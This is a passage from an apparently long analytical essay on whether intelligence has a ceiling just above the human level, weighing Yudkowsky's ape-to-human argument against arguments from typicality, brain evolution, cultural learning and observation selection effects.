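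The principle of mediocrity is a strong argument against an accidental ceiling, which few people believe in anyway, but it has little effect on a ceiling that somebody can explain. The 10% is only an illustration. Deutsch's claim that there is no level of understanding above the human one would supply a cause, at least for a ceiling on understanding. Another possible cause is that we are the first species on Earth to build technology, if selection somehow placed that species near a limit. A reader who finds such proposals hopeless should end up near 1%, and a reader who finds one convincing can reasonably end up far above 10%. Saying only that there might be some cause is a much weaker argument, because an unspecified cause could just as well put the ceiling at ten or a thousand times the human level.

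### Did anybody draw us at random?

Cosmologists have argued about typicality in more detail than anyone else. Some of them assume that we are typical observers in a vast universe, or in a collection of universes, and use this to infer what the whole is like. In *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, Vilenkin applies this reasoning to the constants of nature. He weights each possible universe by its number of civilisations and expects our constants to be close to the most probable values, though he warns that such predictions may be wrong.

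*Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) argues that many such calculations commit a "selection fallacy" by proceeding as if some physical process had picked us at random. For example, one theory might predict intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter and another might predict none. Jupiter is so large that, on the first theory, these beings would far outnumber humans. Someone who insisted that humans are typical would have to reject the first theory without looking at Jupiter, which seems absurd.

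Hartle and Srednicki trace the error to a single factor. With *H* humans and *J* jovians, someone who assumes we are typical multiplies each theory's likelihood by *H*/(*H* + *J*), the chance that a random draw would pick a human. But if noticing that you are human were such a draw, two human authors would count as two draws and have to square the factor. They shouldn't, because whether one of them is human is not independent of whether the other is. Hartle and Srednicki conclude that a preference for typicality should be stated explicitly in the prior.

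Other physicists think that this goes too far. Both sides consider a toy universe that passes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are a thousand cycles, and one theory makes all of them red while a rival theory makes only one red. We see red. Hartle and Srednicki count only the fact that at least one observer sees red. If observers are almost certain to exist in every cycle, both theories predict that fact, so our observation doesn't favor either theory. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, replies that a theory's probabilities for all the possible observations must add up to one. Under the rival theory, Hartle and Srednicki's count gives red and blue each a probability near one, for a total of nearly two. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) makes a similar objection and calculates that the rival theory has a probability of only 1 in 1,001 once we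 have seen red.

*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) defends typicality as an assumption every experimenter already makes. In a large enough universe, some laboratory will get any given result by luck, so if a theory only had to predict that the result occurs somewhere, no experiment could count against it. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) tests assumptions about typicality together with the theories they accompany, and finds the principle of mediocrity more questionable than its supporters generally claim.

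Page's side seems to have the stronger argument about the coloured cycles, where the possible observations really are alternatives. But that argument doesn't carry over to intelligence. In the cosmological cases there are many observers, at least in theory, and we can ask which of them we are. There is no population of beings spread evenly between zero intelligence and the maximum from which the best human mathematicians were drawn. So even if Page is right, the first row of the table has no random process behind it. The logarithmic rows don't need one, because they rest on an openly stated prior, as Hartle and Srednicki ask, which anyone can dispute.

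In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch gives a different argument against typicality. He disputes Stephen Hawking's remark that humanity is just a chemical scum on a moderate-sized planet. He points out that about 80% of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which we are not made of, and that a concentration of ordinary matter like the Solar System is a rare exception. He is right about our surroundings, and this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that we must be average, but it doesn't show that unexplained coincidences are likely. Our unusual location has ordinary causes, since gravity gathers matter into stars and planets, and creatures like us could hardly live in the space between them.

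### Does ignorance count as evidence?

Norton's objection applies to the logarithmic rows as well. In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) argues that people often confuse having no evidence for a claim with having evidence against it. He compares two theories about other universes in which Planck's constant, a basic quantity in physics, takes different values. In one, a known law scatters the values widely, so any narrow interval is improbable and we have good reason to bet against it. In the other, we know nothing about the values. If we represent this ignorance by spreading probability thinly, we will again be nearly certain that the value lies outside the narrow interval, but Norton says that this confidence comes entirely from the choice of mathematics.

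Norton points out that a pack of cards doesn't by itself give the ace of hearts a probability of 1/52, because someone has to shuffle the pack and deal. Nobody knows of any law that distributes ceilings on intelligence at random, so the narrowness of the interval between *h* and 1.1*h* doesn't by itself make a ceiling there improbable. Norton's alternative is to give every claim that the evidence leaves completely open the same neutral degree of support, however broad or narrow the claim is. Under that rule, "the ceiling is within 10% of us" and "the ceiling is somewhere else" would have equal support, and the principle of mediocrity would not count against the first.

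This seriously weakens the case for the word "heavily". If we knew nothing about intelligence, the 0.7% would mostly reflect the choice of a logarithmic distribution. But Norton's rule doesn't support a near-human ceiling either. Anyone who confidently claims that machines can't go far beyond us is claiming positive support for that same narrow interval, and needs evidence for it. Norton's neutral state also applies only to complete ignorance, and we do know something about brains, computers and hard problems. Moreover, someone who has to decide whether to prepare for superintelligence can't act on a degree of support that doesn't give any odds.

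Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, offers a compromise that represents ignorance with a set of probability distributions. If we use only the three rows of the table and leave out any special cause, the chance of a ceiling within 1.1*h* would be between 0.3% and 9%, and the chance of one within 2*h* between 2.5% and 50%. Norton rejects such sets because each distribution still has to add up to one, so support for one possibility still counts against the others. For a forecast, though, the ranges reflect our ignorance better than a single figure would. They also show that the argument against a ceiling within 10% of the human level is much stronger than the argument against one within double that level.

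### If we aren't special, why would machines take off at our level?

Many people who expect superintelligence also expect AI to improve itself very quickly once it reaches the human level. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) uses the principle of mediocrity to argue against this. He describes human intelligence as one point on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin that we are little different from the apes, so Walsh sees no reason to treat our intelligence as a tipping point after which progress becomes very rapid. There may still be a tipping point at some other level. Walsh also complains that believers in a human-level tipping point rarely say whether a machine must pass the average person or the smartest person who ever lived.

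Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and wrote that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is at or close to a limit. He added that there is equally little reason to think any limit must be *far* beyond us.

His point about the tipping point is fair, and the same calculation applies to it. If we spread the level at which runaway improvement starts over six orders of magnitude above us, the chance that it falls within 10% of the human level is again about 0.7%. Anyone who uses that figure against the ceiling must also accept it here, unless they can name a cause that would put the tipping point near the human level. One obvious candidate is that humans design AI, so a machine as good as the best human designers could take over the work of improving machines. The human level would then matter because humans are the designers, which doesn't require it to have any special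 place in the cosmos.

Walsh replies that this assumes its conclusion. People may not be intelligent enough to design a machine that can start the process, and even a machine that surpassed them might not be either. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) agrees that runaway improvement may never happen, but thinks it more likely than Walsh does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". Walsh is right that machines taking over the designers' work wouldn't guarantee a runaway, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. But it would give a reason to expect some change in the pace near the human level, since the supply of able researchers would no longer depend on how many people there are to train.

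## Reading the evolution from apes to humans

Yudkowsky's first premise is that the step from ape to human was a small change that brought a very large gain in ability. His figure of a threefold increase in the size of the whole brain roughly matches what biologists have measured. His figure of a sixfold increase in the prefrontal cortex is at the high end of current estimates, and biologists still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex grew out of proportion to the rest of the brain.

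### Three times the brain

An adult human brain is about 1,350 ml. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 ml for *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking relative that lived in Africa about three million years ago. That is much the same as a great ape today. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* also puts the human brain at three times the size of a great ape's. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that it is "around four times" the size of a chimpanzee's, which is smaller than a gorilla's.

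Neuron counts give a similar ratio. In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues broke human brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in samples, and estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop the method, estimates about 28 billion for chimpanzees. Macaques have 6.4 billion, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*.

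The lines that led to humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. At 25 years per generation, seven million years is 280,000 generations. The two genomes differ at a little over 1% of the positions that can be aligned, or about 35 million single DNA letters. Most of these differences probably have no effect, and about half of them arose in the chimpanzee line.

Biologists have connected a few of the genetic changes with brain growth. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, which arose in the human line as copies of older genes, increase the number of neuron-producing cells in laboratory experiments. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes work on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. One stage of division in the cells that give rise to neurons took 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. Small changes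 in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth may therefore have contributed to the size of our brains. But nobody knows how many genetic changes mattered for intelligence, so the case that the overall change was modest rests on anatomy and the short time in which it happened.

### The prefrontal cortex

Yudkowsky's sixfold figure depends on where the boundary of the prefrontal cortex is drawn. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it covers 29% of the surface of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. With those shares, the human prefrontal cortex would be about five times as large as the chimpanzee's if the whole brain is three times as large, and about seven times as large if the brain is four times as large, so Yudkowsky's figure falls within this range.

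Later studies found less of a difference. Semendeferi and colleagues (2002) used magnetic resonance scans and found that the frontal cortex as a whole takes up a similar share of the brain in humans and great apes. Gabi and colleagues (2016) counted neurons and found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. But Donahue and colleagues (2018) found that the prefrontal share was larger in humans than in chimpanzees, by 1.2 times for grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, and 1.7 times for white matter, which contains the connecting fibres. Since the human brain is three times as large overall, this makes the region between 3.6 and 5.1 times as large.

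Much of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013) counted only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and found 7.6% of cortical neurons there. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) cites a study that also included areas involved in planning movement. The prefrontal cortex has about 29% of cortical neurons by that definition, almost four times as many. The review gives a sixfold difference between humans and chimpanzees, but only for Broca's area, which is important for speech, and the anterior insula. According to *A Brain for Speech*, recent evidence suggests that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher-order areas at the side and back of the brain.

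The dispute has little effect on the argument about a ceiling. If the prefrontal cortex did not grow disproportionately, humans got their abilities with more of the same tissue, which is an even simpler change than the one Yudkowsky described. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* supports this view and gives the very large total number of neurons as the most likely explanation for human cognition. The premise would be harder to defend if the decisive change was in the wiring, because nobody has measured how large that change was.

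### What the skulls show

For most of the period since the split, brains hardly grew. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the earliest hominins (the human side of the split) at about 350 ml. In the 193 fossils that *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-examined, volumes stayed below or only slightly above 500 ml until about two million years ago. Brains then became much larger in our own genus, *Homo*. Most *Homo erectus* populations had volumes between 900 and 1,150 ml, according to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025).

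Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into a single series of 233 specimens covering 3.19 million years, or about 127,600 generations. Over the whole series, volume grew by about 50% per million years. He divided the record into four phases:

- little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago
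- little change from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago
- growth from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago

The phases appear only after he groups the fossils into 100,000-year bins and smooths the averages. Without the binning and smoothing, the series as a whole changes less than a random walk would.

Gingerich also estimated that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which almost exactly matches the median in field studies of living species. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the net change over the whole period was more than a thousand times slower. Evolution therefore didn't need exceptional speed to enlarge the human brain, which fits Yudkowsky's phrase about the lack of apparent difficulty.

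Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated brain growth within species from differences between species. They used 285 skulls, adjusted for body size, and repeated each analysis a thousand times with different plausible dates and family trees. Brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. This contradicts the older view that brain size jumped when new species appeared and then stayed constant. It also fits poorly with the long pauses Gingerich reported, although he pooled the specimens into one broad lineage and did not adjust for body size. Both studies find substantial growth in the last 700,000 years, when we might have expected growth to slow if a ceiling were near.

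According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, average endocranial volume peaked at 1,499 ml in the late Palaeolithic and then fell. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the fall at about 10% in the last 10,000 years.

Natural selection may not have driven the growth steadily, either. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested six models of evolution on 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to *Homo sapiens*, a random walk with no preferred direction received 96% of the support and steady directional selection about 4%. For overall braincase size, the best model was one in which size fluctuates around a fixed average. I would not conclude that selection was unimportant, because the skulls form only six successive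 groups in the *Homo sapiens* lineage and the scoring penalises models with more parameters, so the analysis could easily favour a simpler model even if there was a real trend. In the Neanderthal lineage, leaving out the earliest group changed which models fitted best. Still, the result weakens the view that evolution moved steadily towards larger brains without resistance.

### What a nearby ceiling would have looked like

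Yudkowsky infers from this history that the returns on improving a brain were not visibly falling when humans appeared. He notes that about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million separate *erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. He acknowledges that these are just three named points on a continuous record, but answers that changes in tools, campfires and throat shapes also look like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

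A logistic curve shows how much this can tell us. It describes growth that is nearly exponential at first and slows as it approaches a limit:

d*I*/d*t* = *rI*(1 − *I*/*K*)

Here *I* is intelligence on some scale with a true zero, *K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the relative growth rate when *I* is very small. Dividing the equation by *I* gives the relative growth rate, *r*(1 − *I*/*K*). If the ceiling is 1.2 times the human level, this rate has fallen to 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%, of its early value by the time *I* reaches the human level. If the ceiling is ten times the human level, the rate is 90% of its early value at that point.

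Nobody observed the early value, so a fairer comparison is between humans and an ancestor with a third of the human level.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the human level | Relative growth at a third of the human level | Relative growth at the human level | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% of *r* | 9% of *r* | 13% |
| 1.2 | 72% of *r* | 17% of *r* | 23% |
| 2 | 83% of *r* | 50% of *r* | 60% |
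| 10 | 97% of *r* | 90% of *r* | 93% |
| 100 | 99.7% of *r* | 99% of *r* | 99% |

A record of ancestral intelligence would therefore help us distinguish a ceiling at 1.2 times the human level from one at ten times. It would not help us distinguish a ceiling at ten times from one at a hundred, because the slowdown would be too slight to detect in either case.

Even the first comparison is harder than the table suggests. Suppose the rise from a third of the human level to the human level is divided into two steps, each multiplying intelligence by about 1.73. The second step takes about 1.9 times as long as the first if the ceiling is 1.2 times the human level, and 1.04 times as long if the ceiling is ten times the human level. A factor of 1.9 is easy to miss in a fossil record with an 800,000-year pause in the middle. It would also disappear if selection for intelligence became about twice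 as strong in the later period. Yudkowsky thinks it very plausible that selection on brains intensified as hominins did more with them, so he cannot infer the returns directly from the dates.

Growth might also not follow this curve. An absolute limit could stop it suddenly, with no slowdown beforehand, and we could not rule out such a limit from the fossils.

I think the lack of a visible slowdown is weak evidence against a ceiling just above us. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a record like ours if the ceiling is just above us, and a 90% chance if it is far away. The odds of a near-human ceiling then fall by a factor of 1.8. A starting probability of 10.6%, the earlier figure that included a 10% chance of a special cause, would fall to about 6%.

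### Why brain size is a poor measure

Human brain volume has not grown for at least 10,000 years, yet people invented writing, science and computers in that time. If we treated volume as intelligence and applied the curve to it, we would get a very different answer, that we had already reached the ceiling.

Brain size is an imperfect guide to intelligence in other comparisons too. Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes how *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 ml, no larger than an ape's. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and Yudkowsky points out that childhood nutrition and disease may account for part of that. He adds that a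 brain 25% larger than average cannot automatically bring superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large without being superintelligent.

Fossils cannot supply the missing information about wiring, because better wiring would leave almost no trace in them. Scientists study ancient brains through endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the skull. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* explains that endocasts preserve the brain's volume and some coarse features of its surface, but even the pattern of folds is hard to read.

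Yudkowsky therefore uses the fourfold increase in brain size as evidence about the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain, not as a measure of how intelligence grows with size. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms, and that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to produce human intelligence, evolution would have done it sooner.

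The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking were worth little, evolution would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Hominin brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue worth more than before. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may install so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

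This argument is better than a simple comparison of sizes because it doesn't assume that volume equals intelligence. But it also applies to the recent decline. If brains shrank while their wiring was still improving, the value of extra tissue had levelled off. Yudkowsky accepts in a footnote that this may have happened, either because extra neurons stopped adding much to intelligence or because extra intelligence stopped adding much to the number of surviving children. Only the first reason would suggest a ceiling, and only for brains of our design. The second is possible, since John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met, had one child. The energy that larger brains use and the difficult births they cause could also explain the levelling off.

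He also argues from population genetics. A mutation that raises the average number of offspring by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and would need 875 generations, while one with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and would need about 26,000. Mutations with tiny benefits would therefore have contributed little in the time available, so each improvement that did spread must have brought an appreciable benefit.

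That sets a minimum on the benefit to reproduction, not on the gain in intelligence. If people preferred partners who seemed even slightly cleverer than their rivals, a very small mental advantage could have led to many more children. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility and says it should lower our estimate of the returns.

His remaining argument is that if progress had been getting much harder, other species should have been catching up with the leader, whereas humans have no close competitor. But humans did have one until only about 40,000 years ago, when the Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, died out. Neanderthals inherited much of their intelligence from the same ancestors as we did, so they are not an example of an unrelated species catching up. Still, their disappearance shows that we may lack a close competitor partly because rivals were eliminated.

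### How much of the gap is culture?

All of this assumes that individual humans are far more intelligent than individual apes. The main rival explanation is that humans are only somewhat more intelligent, and that most of the gap in achievement comes from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. No single person could invent a spacecraft from nothing, any more than a chimpanzee could.

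In the best-known experiment on this question, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tested understanding of the physical world, with tasks such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Others tested social skills, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following someone's gaze. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species between 33% and 36%.

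At that age a child's brain is already about four-fifths of its adult size and more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. If extra brain tissue directly improved reasoning about objects, the children should have done better. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised ability to learn from others, which develops early and lets them acquire their other skills. The comparison favours the children in one respect, because the experimenters were human. Two-year-olds are also a poor guide to adults, who reason about the physical world far better than any ape, although nobody knows how much of that ability depends on teaching.

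The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the broader case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the locals also ate, but did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe, and they starved while eating it. Despite their large brains, they could not work out in a few weeks the method that the local people had learned from their ancestors.

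A small improvement in learning from others can have a large effect. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives an example that draws on work by Lewis and Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through a chain of ten people on average before it is lost. At 95%, the average chain is twenty people. A change in the brain that halves copying errors could therefore transform what a society can do while making each member only slightly more intelligent. A commenter on the post pointed out that longer chains for one skill do not mean that people can pass on many more skills, so the example shows how a jump could happen but does not establish that one did.

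*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains why the change would look sudden. Before culture, each animal learned from scratch, and almost everything it learned was lost when it died. Only genes carried improvements forward, and they changed very slowly. Once each generation could build on what the previous one had learned, progress could outpace genetic change.

Yudkowsky accepts that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and that we cannot attribute to better brains the share of the Moon landing that is due to population size and writing. But he argues that these causes depend on each other. He doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if a machine could transfer skills directly from one to another.

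If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, it would be wrong to expect another threefold increase in brain size to bring another gain as large. Yudkowsky answers that we may have barely crossed that threshold, since people pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and text, while AI systems might transfer whole skills perfectly. He grants that going from no accumulation to 1% might bring a larger gain than going from 1% to 99%, but points out that the printing press arrived long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought enormous gains. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some large thresholds, but doubts that we have already crossed every important one.

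I find the cultural explanation convincing enough to discount the first premise heavily. The Moon landing and nuclear power reflect what billions of people did with inherited knowledge, and they don't show that a brain three times as large made individuals enormously more intelligent. But the cultural explanation gives no reason to expect a ceiling just above us. If an unaided human is only slightly more intelligent than an ape, a limit just above humans would also be just above apes, and we would still need to explain it.

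### Was evolution even trying?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which is about how abruptly AI will improve. Some people had cited the leap from chimpanzees to humans as a precedent for an abrupt change. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. In the summary that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Simple changes could therefore have brought large gains once selection began to favour these abilities. But AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects AI to improve more smoothly.

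*Continuing the takeoffs debate* tests the objection by examining why other animals have so little culture. Ngo very roughly estimates a 45% chance that the main reason is that evolution didn't directly select for it, 40% that culture is of little use to animals without more general and social intelligence, and 15% that cultural skills are too complex for them to acquire. The first explanation supports Christiano, while the second would mean that a real threshold exists, whatever evolution was selecting for.

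In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that the outcome is still evidence about what kinds of mind are possible. Selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other people, and the same brains turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant. Since natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in that time, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have been enough to open up many new fields at once. Part of this reply holds even if the cultural explanation is right, because some difference in brains must explain why humans build on their ancestors' knowledge and chimpanzees don't.

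Christiano wasn't writing about ceilings, but his objection weakens the argument for headroom in one way and strengthens it in another. It weakens the argument because, if selection turned to these abilities only late, the rapid gains that followed may have been the easy ones, which would have come quickly whether the ceiling was near or far. In an analogy from the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a physicist learns abstract algebra much faster than a beginner because of years of related practice. The physicist's speed reflects that preparation and doesn't indicate how much algebra is left to learn.

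On the other hand, if selection for these abilities started late, it has had less time to reach a limit. If it began with the growth of the brain two million years ago, there have been at most about 80,000 generations of strong selection. Selection is unlikely to have come close to a limit in so short a time, unless the limit was easy to reach.

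## Correcting for being the first technological species

The whole fossil record comes from a planet on which evolution produced a species able to study fossils. We would find ourselves on such a planet however unlikely that outcome was, so our existence is poor evidence that human intelligence is easy to evolve. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument. But if civilisation develops much faster than brains evolve, the first species to start one should have barely enough intelligence to do it, which appears to strengthen his argument.

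### Planets where evolution failed

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) asks how anyone could know that evolution's success wasn't a fluke. In one scenario it considers, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In another, only one in 10^1000 planets with life gets that far. In either scenario, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

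Shulman and Bostrom were writing about whether people could build human-level AI, not whether intelligence has a ceiling. But the selection effect also bears on Yudkowsky's first premise. If the step from ape to human was so difficult that it failed on almost every planet, nobody would exist on those planets to report the failure.

How much we can infer from our existence depends on which of two rules we use, and the choice is disputed. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers in some class, such as all intelligent beings. It is a form of the typicality assumption that cosmologists argue about. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

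Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, this was certain with heads and had a 1% chance with tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under self-indication, you should have considered tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you saw the room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The room number cancels that advantage exactly, so heads and tails are equally likely.

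The two rules lead to very different conclusions about the evolution of intelligence. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling favours neither the easy nor the hard scenario, since all such beings come from a planet where evolution succeeded. Self-indication favours the easy scenario by a factor of about 10^1000, because it contains that many times more civilisations. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the easy scenario would still be favoured by about 10^976 to one.

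That would save Yudkowsky's premise, but few people should be comfortable with such certainty from so little evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that self-indication also makes us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we gave the idea any positive probability beforehand. Anyone who rejects self-indication for that reason needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

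### Octopuses and crows

Some traits still count as evidence under self-sampling, because we would exist without them. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. We would exist without it, so finding it on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times more likely relative to the first.

Intelligence in distant relatives is useful for the same reason. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Chimpanzees and gorillas are much less informative. As the LessWrong post *The Octopus, the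 Dolphin and Us* explains, an intelligent species will usually have intelligent relatives, so the intelligence of apes isn't independent of ours.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to an animal like a crow. They note, however, that the common ancestor of octopuses and crows already had neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve, and that it may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Octopus and crow brains might also work in ways that don't scale up.

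The more serious limitation of Yudkowsky's argument is that no species outside our close relatives has converged on anything like human intelligence, which is the step he was writing about. This might be because the step is hard, or because the first species to take it prevents others from following. Body plans and lifespans may matter too. Commenters on *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* note that dolphins have no limbs for fine work and that octopuses die after mating, so they can't teach their young.

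### What the timing can show

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligent life is rare. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce us, and the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion. Carter knew of nothing connecting the pace of evolution with the life of a star, so he thought intelligence would typically need either far less time than a star lasts or far more. If it needed far less, we should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that it typically needs far more, and that it evolves in time on only a few planets, by luck.

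Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", meaning essential steps expected to take longer than the whole time available. He first proposed two candidates, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. Later climate models cut the estimate of the remaining habitable time from about 5 billion years to between 1 and 2 billion. That puts our arrival nearer the end of the habitable period, which allows for more hard steps. Carter reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

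The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Shulman and Bostrom draw on, explains the mathematics with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You hear only about the people who succeed. A typical successful run might spend 0.005 and 0.09 hours on the two easiest locks and between 0.25 and 0.32 hours on each of the others. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would take up only 0.2 or 0.3 hours of a successful run. The time spent on a lock in a successful run is therefore a good guide to its difficulty only if the lock is easy.

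So the short time between apes and humans limits how many hard steps could have occurred in it, but doesn't prove that the transition was easy. In this model, the hard steps on successful planets are scattered evenly at random over the time available. Suppose there were five and the last one produced humans. The chance that any of the other four also fell within the last six million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

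This matters for the ceiling because a limit just above humans should have made a series of late improvements difficult. If each had needed billions of years, they would not have fitted into six million, even on a lucky planet. A milder slowdown, such as the doubling time per improvement in the earlier logistic example, would still be visible, because Earth had about a billion habitable years left and a delay of a few million would not have stopped observers from appearing. The selection effect can therefore hide one enormous stroke of luck but not a gradual slowdown. It removes most of the support for the claim that evolution would easily produce humans again, but the lack of a slowdown remains weak evidence against a nearby ceiling, about as strong as before.

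### Were there any hard steps?

Carter's reasoning has the same form as Yudkowsky's. Both treat a match between two apparently unrelated quantities as an unlikely coincidence, and both weaken if someone finds a connection. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose a connection for Carter's case. They argue that humans arrived late because Earth became habitable for us late, which doesn't require any evolutionary step to have been improbable. People need at least 53–59% of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until 420 to 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived here for only about the last 9% of Earth's history.

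Mills and colleagues also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once really did. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first success may have prevented later ones. Human-like intelligence could have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, with our own species then eliminating the others. They claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but not to have falsified it.

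Oxygen explains why no technological species appeared in the first four billion years, but not why hundreds of millions more passed before one did, even though large animals lived on every continent for much of that time. For the step from ape to human, their case relies more on extinct competitors such as the Neanderthals, who were not an independent success.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, take the opposite view. They argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were exceptionally hard steps, which are close to the two Carter originally proposed. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in both cases the code helps to produce its own interpreter. The genome contains the instructions for the molecules that read it. Code and interpreter therefore have to develop together, and in their game-theoretic analysis only a narrow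 range of paths leads to a stable pair. They present this as a conjecture.

If Prokopenko and colleagues are right about language, the step from ape to human may contain the one hard step that the timing allows, in which case Yudkowsky was wrong to think it easy. But the difficulty of reaching human intelligence wouldn't imply a ceiling just above it. Prokopenko and colleagues think the hard part is starting a new kind of information processing, and they expect that doing so expands what evolution can explore.

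### The least intelligent species that could do it

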